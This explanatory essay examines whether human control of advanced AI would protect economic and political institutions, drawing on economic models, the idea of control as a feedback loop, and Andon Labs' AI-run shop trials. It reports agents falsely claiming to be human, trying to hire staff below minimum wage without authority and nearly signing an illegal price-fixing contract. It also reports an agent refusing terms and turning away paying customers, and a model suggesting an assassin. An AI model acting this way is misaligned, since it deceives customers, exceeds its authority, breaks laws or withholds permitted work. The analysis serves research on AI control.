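# Controlling advanced AI's effects on existing economic and political institutions

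## What would it mean to control AI's effects on institutions?

Researchers in AI safety and policy disagree about whether human control over very capable AI would be enough to keep economic and political institutions working. Some hold that if people can monitor AI systems, correct them and switch them off, then markets, firms and governments can absorb AI much as they absorbed earlier technologies. Others reply that the most disruptive uses of AI will be ones its overseers approve of. Much of the dispute arises because the two camps tend to use the word "control" for different things.

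An institution is a lasting set of rules and organisations that orders social life, such as property law, a firm, a market or a parliament. AI enters institutions mainly as AI agents, which are systems that plan and act over many steps with little human direction, for example by buying, selling or hiring.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best people at nearly all cognitive work. Definitions vary, however. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, puts AGI at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence, by its definition, would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. A group that size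 is roughly as large as a big corporation or a whole research field, so a superintelligence in this sense would compete with whole institutions, while an AGI would compete with individual employees.

Today's agents are strong at work whose results a computer can check, and weaker where success is a matter of judgement. The best-known measure comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, timed on human experts, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this length has grown exponentially and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.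 METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. But when METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* adds that, according to usage data from inside OpenAI and Google, agents complete much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmark trend implies.

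### Control of the system, control of the effects

Oversight is people's ability to see what an AI system does, judge it, and correct or stop it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) sets a demanding standard, that people must be able to monitor agents in real time and override them where necessary. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what the people it serves want. Either can exist without the other, since a well-aligned agent may do good work with nobody watching, and good oversight may catch a badly aligned agent before it does harm.

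Both ideas concern the AI system itself, as do the usual definitions of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, defines control as monitoring a system after it is created and intervening when needed to make it behave as desired. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with control extremely costly or impossible to regain.

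Controlling an AI system means that it does only what its overseers allow, while controlling its effects means that its use leaves society working as people want. A hypothetical case shows the difference.

Suppose the accounting firms in a town employ 200 people at an average salary of $60,000. A company based elsewhere starts selling an AI agent that keeps books and files tax returns. The agent follows every instruction, breaks no law, logs each step and stops when told to. It also costs a tenth of what the local firms charge. Within three years, nearly all the clients have switched and the firms have closed. Fifty of the accountants have found other jobs in town at similar pay, and the other 150 have moved away or are out of work. The town's taxable income has fallen by $9 million a year, so at a local income tax rate of 2 per cent, the council loses $180,000 a year. That figure excludes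 any tax lost because cafés and landlords earn less from the accountants.

Nobody lost control of the AI. An inspector could go through its logs line by line and find nothing to correct.

The town may not even be worse off overall. Its shops and builders now pay far less for bookkeeping, and some of that saving will come back as profits or wages. In *AI and the Economy*, Zeytoon-Nejad (2026) treats AI as the latest wave of what the economist Joseph Schumpeter called creative destruction, in which new technologies and firms continually replace older ones. He thinks AI could bring large long-run gains, with short-run trouble over jobs and income distribution. On that view, the accountants' story is ordinary. The example shows that whether the agent behaved well and whether the town can live with the result are separate questions, but it doesn't count against AI.

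Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* argues that safeguards inside AI systems will do nothing to prevent labour disruption or the concentration of power, because both come from permitted uses that profit the systems' providers.

"Nothing" seems too strong, because what to permit is itself a choice. A legislature could require a licensed accountant to sign every return. A well-controlled agent would then stop and wait for the signature, while a badly controlled one might find a way round the requirement. Controlling the system helps control its effects, but somebody has to decide to use it for that purpose. In the example, the seller has no reason to and the council has no authority to.

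*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* largely leaves out the effects AI has on institutions when it works as intended. It now lists "societal resilience" separately from control, citing a growing number of incidents, but that heading mostly covers preparation for malfunction and misuse, and the agenda excludes policy research. An accounting agent that works perfectly, for example, falls largely outside both headings.

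### What "no disruption" can mean

A promise that AI will not disrupt institutions is hard to assess until someone defines disruption, which could mean at least three things.

The weakest standard is that everyone obeys the law. They respect property titles, honor contracts, pay taxes and hold elections on schedule. The accounting agent fully meets this standard. The standard is weak because lawmakers wrote most existing rules for a world in which people do the work. If a tax on wages funds a town, the town can lose that funding as wages disappear, even though everyone complies fully with the tax code.

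A stronger standard is that people keep their economic and political role, meaning that others still need their work, they can bargain over its terms, and their votes still decide something. The town doesn't meet this standard, because most of the accountants have lost their earnings and the leverage their skills gave them, and the remaining voters choose a council that can afford fewer services. If the same thing happened across many occupations and countries at once, the result would be gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and state without any AI seizing power.

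The most demanding standard is that the distribution of power stays as it was. The town fails this standard too, because fees that used to be spread over a dozen local firms now go to one distant company. That company also holds the town's financial records and can raise its prices once there is nobody left to switch to.

Preserving people's role in an institution doesn't guarantee preserving the distribution of power, or vice versa. Suppose an investor had bought all the town's accounting firms and given the staff AI tools. Every accountant would still have a job, but a single owner would control the trade. Or suppose every household in town held an equal share in the company that sells the agent. No household would have gained power relative to another, but nobody would need the accountants. Someone who says that well-controlled AI will leave institutions undisturbed may be right about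 the law but wrong about people's role and the distribution of power, so it matters which of the three they are promising to preserve.

### Control as a feedback loop

If controlling AI's effects differs from controlling the AI itself, it needs its own definition. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) observe that most writing on the subject treats loss of control as a failure to constrain AI's actions, and seldom defines control. They define it as people's ability to set goals they could plausibly attain, and then to attain them reliably. This excludes goals that come true without any action, such as the sun rising, and goals attained by luck.

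The account draws on cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things that Norbert Wiener founded in the 1940s. Its standard example is a thermostat, which might be set to keep an office within two degrees of 20°C. A thermometer measures the room's temperature, the thermostat uses a rule to compare the reading with the target and select an action, and the heater carries it out. Chin and colleagues call these three steps sensing, decision-making and intervention. The thermometer then measures again, picking up the effect of the heating and any change in the weather.

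Control requires more than a working feedback loop. Whoever sets the goals must be able to change them when circumstances change. The system also needs what the cyberneticist Ross Ashby called requisite variety, a range of responses wide enough to handle whatever its surroundings produce. A heating system lacks this if its heater is too weak for a blizzard or its thermostat reads the temperature only once a year. The parts of the system must also not work against the whole. This condition, called goal alignment, applies to employees and departments as well as to AI.

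The town council is in the same position as the person who wants a warm office, but its goal is to pay for local services. Its sensing is slow, because tax receipts fall a year or more after clients start to switch. It makes decisions once a year, when it sets the budget. Its interventions don't fit the problem, because it can tax incomes earned in the town but not the distant company's revenue. Each client who saves money on bookkeeping also unintentionally helps shrink the tax base that pays for the roads. Meanwhile, the company that sells the agent can watch demand by the hour and adjust its prices the same day.

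Chin and colleagues argue that anyone asking whether the AI is under control must also specify who is in control and of which level of goal. The company is in control, but the council isn't. They add that one party can strengthen its control at another's expense, as when a government uses AI against its own people.

Under their definition, the council does not lose control by failing to keep the accounting firms open if cheap AI has made that impossible, but it does lose control if it fails to replace that goal with an attainable one. The council could regain control with faster data, wider powers to tax or a different source of income, all without changing the AI.

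Chin and colleagues collect real cases of each kind of failure, and most of them involve quite ordinary AI:

- Sensing has suffered where pollsters replaced interviews with AI simulations of voters, reportedly at some cost in accuracy. AI developers have a sensing problem of their own. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), their staff review only a small part of what AI agents do, usually after other agents have made a first pass.
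- Courts face a shortage of variety that comes from outside. Fabricated evidence has become cheap to produce and remains expensive to check, so a court with all its old powers can still fall behind.
- The payments company Klarna reduced its own variety. In 2024 it reported that an AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer-service chats, and it let its workforce shrink. Service on unusual cases got worse, and Klarna later conceded that it had gone too far and resumed hiring.
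- In the Netherlands, between 2013 and 2019, officials used AI to flag benefit claimants as high-risk. The system's working goal had drifted from the intended one, and the state wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud.

People can lose control simply because AI disrupts the loop they were relying on. No AI gained control of anything in these cases.

One complaint about this account is that it covers too much. Chin and colleagues readily accept that missing a train or losing an election counts as a loss of control. Used this broadly, "loss of control" is a weaker warning than it is in the *International AI Safety Report*. They respond that we should watch whether a loss is recoverable and whether it spreads from minor goals to important ones. Klarna could hire people again, but the town might find that harder once its young people have stopped training as accountants.

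The opposite objection is that nobody ever controlled an economy or a political system, so there is no control to lose. Watson and Brezovec, two theorists the paper discusses, argue that outsiders can only perturb such systems, not command them. Chin and colleagues reply that shaping conditions is a form of control. A delivery company gets parcels delivered by setting routes and bonuses, without steering each truck, and governments use taxes and licences in a similar way. This seems right, but it makes control a matter of degree, so anyone who claims that an institution has lost control needs to say how much it had before.

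The paper's boldest claim is that humanity might keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. This is believable for the accounting agent, since a council with the right tax powers would not need any say over the software. It is much harder to believe for a superintelligence, which DeepMind's researchers define as a system that outperforms tens of thousands of experts. Under the principle of requisite variety, a controller needs a range of responses that matches the disturbances it faces, and no council or ministry could match such a system. Chin and colleagues acknowledge that AI could, in an extreme case, bring more variety into the world than any human system can handle. At that level, controlling AI's effects probably does depend on controlling the AI itself.

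## What kind of economic actor is advanced AI assumed to be?

People who forecast AI's effects on markets and governments often mean different things by "AI". Some mean something like a better spreadsheet. Others mean a worker who never sleeps, a broker who acts for a client, or a new participant in the economy with its own aims and money. Control would have to achieve something different in each case, and many forecasters don't say which one they assume.

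Economists have mostly treated AI as a tool, a capital good like a lathe or a tax program. A person decides what needs doing, and the AI makes that person more productive. If the town's accountants had used the bookkeeping agent to serve more clients each, it would have been a tool. Controlling a tool largely means controlling its owners and users, and the law already has ways to do that, such as rules on product safety, fraud and competition.

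AI becomes a substitute for labour once a firm can buy the same work from either an accountant or a machine. This can happen even if the machine has no goals and follows every instruction. Overseers who stop the machine from doing bad work still can't prevent its good work from being cheap, so the accountants' future depends on prices and on who owns the machines.

AI can also act as an agent for a person or organisation, called the principal. Economists have long studied this relationship between people, such as shareholders and managers. Shareholders can't watch everything a manager does or foresee every decision, so they rely on instructions, audits and bonuses. When the agent is an AI, the same problem is one of alignment and oversight.

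An AI could also have goals that no principal gave it, and an income to spend on them. Controlling it would be more like restraining a rival firm or a foreign power than managing an employee. An owner's self-interest normally does a lot to keep tools and staff under control, but it wouldn't help here because the AI would not be working for the owner.

One system may fit several of these descriptions, but an economic model built on one of them can't capture the problems specific to another. For example, a model that treats AI as a piece of machinery can't be used to study whether AI will disobey.

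### RAND's Tool World and Agent World

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), published by the American research organisation RAND, estimates how much economic growth depends on whether AI is modelled as a tool or as an agent. In its Tool World, output depends on capital, technology and the number of human workers. AI can speed up technological progress by helping researchers, but it never counts as a worker. In its Agent World, the labour force is the number of people plus the number of AI agents, with each agent doing the work of between one and ten people. Agents also do research on their own. Their number grows with the stock of computing hardware, which gets 15 per cent cheaper every year until its price reaches a floor. At some date between 2026 and 2030, agents become able to multiply faster than the hardware does.

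Many of these quantities are guesses, so Sytsma simulated both worlds 1,000 times from 2025 to 2045 with different values. The economy grew by 1.8 per cent a year without AI and by 2.0 per cent in Tool World. In Agent World, growth averaged 5.8 per cent, with a median of 4.6 per cent, and by 2045 GDP was on average 3.55 times that of Tool World. Tool World did better in about 2 per cent of runs, when the agents were inefficient and short of computing power.

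A minority of explosive runs accounts for much of the 3.55 figure. An economy that grew at Agent World's median rate for 20 years would end up only about 1.65 times as large as Tool World. Some of the gap also follows from the definitions, under which human population growth limits Tool World's growth. Sytsma calls the direction of the result unsurprising.

More important for control, Agent World assumes that researchers have already solved alignment. It also assumes that AI and people are perfect substitutes, and that the economy adjusts without mass unemployment or political backlash. The model therefore gives a rough idea of what autonomy would be worth if control worked, but provides no evidence on whether autonomous AI would be controllable.

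Sytsma also estimates that, to make up for the output Tool World forgoes until 2045, its safety benefits would have to be worth about 1.2 times a year's GDP to a very risk-averse planner and about 2.8 times to a much less cautious one. Either threshold is easy to meet if the alternative carries any real chance of catastrophe. But the incentives to hurry are also large. Bringing forward by one year the date when agents can multiply is worth about 60 per cent of a year's GDP in the median run. Growth took off only in runs where AI agents made up at least 90 per cent of researchers, so a country that kept people in most research jobs for oversight would also give up most of the gain.

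Agent World treats AI as a substitute for labour. Its agents have no aims of their own, and nobody has to motivate or supervise them. Sytsma notes that the welfare conclusions could fail if the returns from AI labour went mainly to the AI systems themselves.

### Comparative advantage and the wage ceiling

GDP doesn't measure what a worker would earn. Optimists about wages often appeal to comparative advantage, associated with the nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary still gains by hiring one, because typing takes time away from surgery. By the same reasoning, people would find work even beside an AI that was better than them at everything, since the AI would have more valuable things to do. The economists Benzell and Fradkin discuss a version of this argument in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, in which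 people are like ants next to an AGI. The AGI might still gain from trading with the ants because even an AGI has opportunity costs, meaning that whatever it does, it gives up something else it could have done.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out what this implies for pay. Restrepo is a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic. He writes the amount of any kind of work that gets done as

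X = L + Q/α

Here L is the hours of human work, Q is the computing power machines contribute, and α is the computing power needed to replace one hour of human work. Restrepo defines AGI as the know-how that makes α finite for every kind of work, including physical and social work. On this view, a therapist's human touch makes α larger but doesn't rule out automation.

Because of the plus sign, compute can replace people at a fixed rate. No employer will pay more for an hour of labour than for the compute that would replace it, so the hourly wage cannot exceed α times the price of a unit of compute. If α is 10, the ceiling is $0.20 an hour when a unit costs $0.02 and $30 when it costs $3. Comparative advantage holds in both cases, but it implies only that some trade between people and AI is worthwhile, not that the wage is enough to live on.

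Better software also lowers the ceiling on wages. If engineers cut α from 10 to 1 while compute stays at $3 a unit, the most anyone can earn falls from $30 to $3 an hour. Restrepo assumes that α eventually stops falling.

The harm from a wage of 20 cents would depend on what it buys. If 20 cents' worth of compute does an hour's work, competition should also push down the price of whatever an hour's work produces. Restrepo argues more generally that in an efficient economy, workers as a whole must earn at least as much, measured in goods, as they did before any AI arrived. A group of workers could always withdraw into a zone without AGI and produce what they produced before, and in an efficient economy they would do so if it raised total output.

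This only works if compute and labour are the only scarce resources. A farmer in the AGI-free zone also needs land, and may have to outbid companies that want it for data centres and solar farms, which would be impossible on 20 cents an hour. Restrepo acknowledges the problem but thinks it is limited, partly because AGI would help expand the supply of resources such as land and energy. His result also concerns workers' total pay, so pay can still fall for people with particular skills.

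Restrepo explains why people wouldn't keep any essential trades to themselves, though Ricardo's principle might seem to suggest they would. If people alone grew the food while AI did everything else, food output would stay roughly fixed as the rest of the economy grew many times larger. Food would then become so valuable that it would be profitable to put compute into farming. He calls this kind of work "bottleneck" work and shows that all of it is eventually automated. People may keep "supplementary" work, which the economy can grow without, perhaps including crafts, hospitality and the work of judges. But their pay stays under the same ceiling, because a higher wage would make it worth using machines instead.

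Meanwhile the labour share, the part of national income that goes to people for their work, shrinks towards zero. If everyone's labour is worth 100 units of compute and the economy also has 100 units of actual compute, workers get at most half of national income. If the actual compute grows to 9,900 units, they get at most 1 per cent. This can happen without wages falling, because nearly all the growth goes to whoever owns the computers.

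How abruptly automation changes pay depends on whether compute or algorithms are scarce. If compute is scarce, firms automate tasks as they can afford it, and pay adjusts gradually. If compute is plentiful and only the right algorithm is missing, the last task in an occupation that still needs workers can be automated as soon as somebody finds that algorithm, and those workers can lose much of their pay. A council that sets its budget once a year could probably cope with the gradual change.

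Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, accept much of this framework but consider the benefit to workers "much less assured". Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, whereas today's workers would start from partial automation. They point out that wages have historically fallen when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. AI may also be unable to replace some work at any α. For example, people watch athletes partly because the athletes are human. Finally, every step of the wage argument assumes that firms pay workers what their work is worth, and Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian worry that the owners of AI could gain enough political power that firms no longer do.

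They also doubt that the end state is near. Chip performance per dollar is improving more slowly than it used to, and one study they cite found that people would remain cheaper than computer vision for many tasks for decades, even if the cost of automating those tasks halved every year. If so, the transition matters more than the end state, and institutions have longer to adapt.

### Instructions that cannot cover everything

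Restrepo's machines do whatever work firms put them to. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) question whether firms could count on that. They compare training an AI to writing an employment contract, which is always incomplete because an employer can't cover every situation an employee will meet. Developers face the same difficulty when they specify what to reward an AI for during training. In situations they didn't anticipate, the AI may turn out to be optimising something other than what they intended. They can't simply inspect the system to find out what it is optimising, because its workings are largely opaque.

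A client might ask an AI accounting agent to minimise her tax bill within the law without saying how much risk of an audit she will accept, or whether she would move her business to another county to save $500. A human accountant would probably know to ask. Contracts between people have many such gaps too, but custom, reputation and common sense fill most of them, and a court can settle the rest. It is uncertain how much of that carries over to AI agents. Hadfield and Koh mention a model that researchers had trained to write insecure code. It later suggested that a user with marital problems hire an assassin, though nobody had trained it to give such advice.

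Mistakes of this sort can also add up across a market. Hadfield and Koh consider AI agents that shop for people and sometimes misjudge what their principals want. If a million households use such agents and the errors are independent, one household's surplus coffee offsets another's shortage, and the price of coffee still reflects how much people like it. But if most of the agents run on the same model, and that model overrates one brand, the brand's price rises as if people had come to prefer it. Growers then plant more of the beans it uses than people's tastes justify, though no single household would notice much. Such errors aren't always harmful. Hadfield and Koh cite a model in which they lower prices enough to leave consumers better off.

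Even an agent that does exactly what its principal wants can cause trouble. In bargaining, it often helps to send a negotiator who cares less about reaching a deal than you do. People can choose an AI's preferences much more freely than an employee's, so both sides may build very stubborn agents. If a sale would create $100 of value and each agent refuses to accept less than $60 of it, there is no sale, even though both agents are under their principals' control.

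The incomplete-contract argument implies that obedience to the instructions as written is too weak a test of whether an AI agent is under control. It doesn't show that AI agents are uncontrollable, any more than it shows that employees are. Somebody has to decide when an agent should fill a gap in its instructions by itself and when it should stop and ask, and Hadfield and Koh treat this as an open design question.

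### Machines that make machines

A small gap between what people want and what machines do could grow if the machines also produce their successors. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024), which Hadfield and Koh discuss, models this process and reaches a very bleak conclusion.

The model economy uses machines and electricity to make consumer goods and more machines. Each machine runs software that determines how much of its output goes into building new machines before people get the rest, and it copies that software onto every machine it builds. Ideally, each machine replaces itself exactly once. For example, if a machine produces three units of output before it wears out, one unit goes into its replacement and people get the other two.

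Suppose a copying error produces a machine that builds 1.1 replacements and leaves 1.9 units for people. Hardly anyone would notice, but its descendants would inherit the error. If one machine in a thousand has it, and all machines get the same amount of electricity, the faulty machines will outnumber the others after about 73 generations.

Whether the market can prevent this depends on what buyers can see. Ely and Szentes work through three cases:

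- Buyers can tell exactly which software a machine runs. They can then pay nothing for the faulty machines, and a firm that owns one can't make money by building more, so it buys less electricity and the faulty line dies out. The efficient economy can survive.
- Buyers can't tell machines apart at all. Faulty and sound machines fetch the same price and get the same electricity, so the faulty ones take over.
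- Buyers see a noisy report of how many new machines the seller's machine built, and they can adjust their offers to it. One might expect good monitoring to give nearly the same result as perfect monitoring. It doesn't. However precise the report is, as long as it is not perfect, the faulty machines still take over.

The last result depends on the relative size of two effects. A machine that over-copies slightly has a slight advantage in reproduction, but it is also slightly more likely to be detected and lose out in the market. As the deviation gets smaller, the market loss shrinks much faster than the advantage. If the loss shrinks with the square of the deviation, for example, a machine that deviates a tenth as much has a tenth of the advantage and a hundredth of the loss. So some deviation is always small enough to spread. In the only stable outcome, machines make only machines and human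 consumption is zero.

People still own all the firms and electricity at that point, and they can still unplug any machine. But machines and electricity have a price of zero because they no longer help make anything people want. This happens without anyone breaking the law or any machine planning to take over. Owning capital may therefore not protect people, since the capital they own in this scenario is worthless.

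The conclusion depends on many assumptions. The machines must pass on their own software, and that software must determine how output divides between people and new machines. People can choose how much electricity to supply but can't correct the code. The total supply of electricity is fixed, firms compete and take prices as given, and no regulator steps in. Ely and Szentes also compare growth rates but give no dates, so the collapse might take a very long time.

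Ely and Szentes intend the copying in their model as a stylised picture of AI that helps to produce and spread more AI, including AI that helps to train its successors. Taken literally, the copying assumption looks weak. Living things can't check their genes against a master copy, but a company can install software on every new machine from a tested master and check that the files match, which would break the chain of inheritance. This check doesn't work for a newly trained AI system, because it is not a copy of anything and has no master file to compare it with. Their model therefore becomes more relevant as AI does more of the work of building AI.

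Some philosophers object to evolutionary arguments of this kind. *The Selfish Machine*, a reply to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, argues that people choose which AI systems to keep, much as breeders chose docile animals, so even a ruthless market need not favour selfish AI. It agrees that AI reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger. The breeding argument is good when breeders can see the trait they are selecting for. In Ely and Szentes's economy, every buyer would reject the faulty machines, but buyers can't reliably recognise them.

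### Do the economists' assumptions still hold?

All these models use concepts from an economy of people. Kulveit's *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (2026) argues that this makes most economic modelling of a world with AGI irrelevant or misleading. Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, has few objections to the mathematics. He thinks the hard part of economics is reducing the world to a few variables, and that sufficiently advanced AI may violate assumptions so basic that economists don't notice making them.

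An economic model that assumes property ownership also assumes a government, because owning a house or a share often means having an entry in a database that a state is willing to enforce. Economists also usually treat what people want as given, but an AI far more capable than people might shape their wants as easily as parents shape those of a five-year-old. Models of competition require a definite number of competitors, which is hard to establish if AI systems can copy themselves or merge. If AI systems own capital and have their own goals, their spending should arguably count as consumption, in which case GDP could soar while people got none of the benefit.

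Kulveit also disputes the argument from comparative advantage. A surgeon hires a secretary because she can't do both jobs at once, whereas an AI can start another copy of itself. Comparative advantage still holds, but it is compatible with a wage 10,000 times below the legal minimum. Kulveit adds that the effective wage may then be zero, because small frictions such as a person's slowness outweigh the benefit of hiring them.

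Here he and Restrepo are closer than they seem. Another copy needs compute to run on, so the AI still has an opportunity cost, the price of that compute, which also sets Restrepo's ceiling. They differ over how cheap compute will become and over the frictions. Restrepo's equation leaves out the frictions by assuming that an hour of human work always adds something. In practice, an hour of a person's work can cost more to supervise than it contributes.

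Kulveit supports the general complaint with a calculation. If a forecast ignores ten considerations, each with a 40 per cent chance of overturning it, the forecast has only a 0.6 per cent chance of holding. This is a useful warning against false confidence, but the figure deserves little weight because it assumes the ten considerations are independent, and errors in economic models often aren't.

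Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, argues that the words "labour" and "capital" both mislead people about AGI. Factories can turn out AGIs like capital goods, but an AGI could also learn new jobs and found companies like a person. He combines two familiar economic patterns. More workers don't push wages down permanently, because they also find new things to do, and products get cheaper to make as firms make more of them. If both patterns hold for AGI, each new batch creates further uses for AGI and also makes the next batch cheaper. Byrnes concludes that the market for AGI has no equilibrium price, and that AGI building more AGI would produce faster growth than any in economic history.

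Some economists agree with him. Growiec, an economics professor, writes that his colleagues usually assume, without saying so, that AI will always be "a tool in people's hands". He proposes replacing the division between capital and labour with one between physical work and information processing.

Others could fairly reply that a market can be in equilibrium while it grows explosively, as long as supply matches demand at each moment. In Restrepo's model, compute grows without limit and every market still clears. But Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given, so his model omits the loop that Byrnes describes. Thompson and colleagues make the same criticism and urge economists to model how compute gets produced. Sytsma includes a version of the loop, and growth is explosive in some of his runs. So economists have the tools to represent what Byrnes has in mind, but only if they first assume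 that kind of AI.

Byrnes raises another objection that is harder to answer. Economics students learn that trade is better than isolation, but a party much stronger than its neighbours may do better still by taking what they have. Restrepo's wage argument assumes that everybody trades. Even in Ely and Szentes's economy, people keep their property and the ability to shut the AI down. Thompson and colleagues consider what happens if power displaces markets, but they mean the power of AI's human owners. None of these models includes an AI with its own goals and the means to seize resources, and Sytsma's explicitly rules one out by assuming that alignment succeeds.

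Economists have begun to question their own assumptions. In a speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the politician and economist Andrew Leigh urged them to ask whether their models' assumptions about information remain reliable now that AI takes part in learning, contracting and choice. Hadfield and Koh advise against keeping the old economic models and just relabelling the people in them as AI. Some experiments have found that language models choose much like the rational agents in economics textbooks, but other work disputes whether language models have stable preferences at all, and small departures from human behaviour can have large effects once many agents interact. Hadfield and Koh think there is too little evidence on how AI agents behave. Experiments with AI-run businesses have started to provide some.

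## How do AI agents behave when they run businesses and set prices?

Much of the evidence on AI-run businesses comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents by having them run businesses. Its trials began with simulated vending machines and have grown to include an office shop, a boutique with employees and several online businesses. Most of the real businesses lost money, at least at first. People were also standing by to rescue them, so the results are harder to interpret than they appear in headlines.

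### Project Vend

In early 2025, Andon Labs and the AI company Anthropic put an agent nicknamed Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. Claudius, which used the model Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran the shop for about a month. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were nearly all Anthropic staff, over the messaging service Slack. People from Andon Labs restocked the shelves for an hourly fee. They also acted as the wholesaler, though Claudius was not told this.

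The shop lost money, largely because Claudius was too obliging. It sold tungsten cubes at a loss and offered a 25 per cent discount to staff, who made up 99 per cent of its customers. When one customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a while it told people to send payments to an account that didn't exist. It also spent a night and a morning claiming to be a person who would deliver orders in a blue blazer. Anthropic could not work out what had triggered this.

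Anthropic's December 2025 update on *Project Vend* reports that a second phase largely eliminated loss-making weeks. Claudius now ran on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. It could see what each item had cost, compare suppliers online and collect payment before ordering, but it still had to ask a human before buying anything. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to making Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them.

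Adding an AI boss helped less. Anthropic appointed a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive, partly to stop the giveaways. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but Cash approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds, which cost the shop just as much as discounts. Anthropic suspects that the business made money despite its chief executive. Both agents ran on the same model, so Cash shared many of the first agent's blind spots.

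People also had to stop the agents from breaking the law. The two were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, which a 1958 US statute forbids. Claudius tried to hire a security guard, which it had no authority to do, at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It also accepted an unsupported claim about a vote and announced that a staff member was now the chief executive. Customers needed no technical skill for any of this. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* recounts that when Wall Street Journal reporters got their own agent with $1,000, it bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

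In June 2026, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that he didn't think humans could do much better than the agent running the office shop, though he has an interest in saying so. Anthropic had also noticed by then that its staff were getting tired of trying to trick the agent, so part of the improvement may have come from fewer attempts to trick it.

### Andon Market

Andon Labs next put an agent in charge of employees. In spring 2026 it opened Andon Market, a San Francisco boutique selling things like candles, books and snacks. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) puts the lease at $7,500 a month for three years. The agent, Luna, had $100,000, a corporate credit card and instructions to make a profit. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch, according to the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, and later on newer Claude models. Luna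 chose the products, advertised the jobs and interviewed about 20 applicants by video call with its camera off.

The people Luna hired legally work for Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. As a second safeguard, a program constantly compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts staff to any breach, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026).

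After five months the balance had fallen to $61,186, according to TIME magazine figures in The Indian Express' *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US* (2026). If the rent comes out of Luna's budget, five months' rent would account for nearly all of the drop.

Luna was a lenient manager. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that Luna approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop with no staff and forced it to close. Luna also posted one employee's salary in a public channel and messaged people late at night. One shop assistant said she had to "boss the boss" because Luna forgot things.

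In August, Andon Labs announced that Luna had become the first AI boss known to have fired a human employee, who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. But according to the logs, as reported by The Indian Express, Luna had written an employee handbook and then lost track of it, and looked for the rules only after an Andon Labs staff member prompted it. It then recommended a formal warning. The staff member replied that people had already spoken to the employee several times, and asked Luna to consider whether the job was "really the right fit". Petersson conceded that this was a leading question. Luna recommended dismissal only after this message, and people at the lab reviewed the decision and carried it out.

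Human oversight, which is usually meant to restrain an AI system, here pushed the AI towards a harsher decision than it had first proposed. We can therefore learn very little from the episode about how an unsupervised AI manager would treat staff. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose to the shop except marketing for Andon Labs. The founders say they want to find out how much autonomy an AI can responsibly have before others hand over more. Both could be true. The logs are useful either way, but the shop's publicity value is a good reason to read them rather than the announcement.

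### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

The most recent trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench), used the strongest public models and had less human steering. AI models think up businesses and compete to make the most profit from real customers. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the design. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each launched five businesses on 30 November 2026. Each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting and email. The agents had to offer easy refunds, deliver within 24 hours and sell something a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot. They could not contact strangers to find customers, and the rules also barred human help.

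All 15 businesses lost money, $2,742 altogether.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $697.91 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra ranked first without selling anything. It spent little on advertising, refused to accept websites' terms for any of its businesses and asked people for help 21 times. It also interpreted the 24-hour rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. An agent that did nothing would have beaten all three models, so the ranking is a poor measure of business ability.

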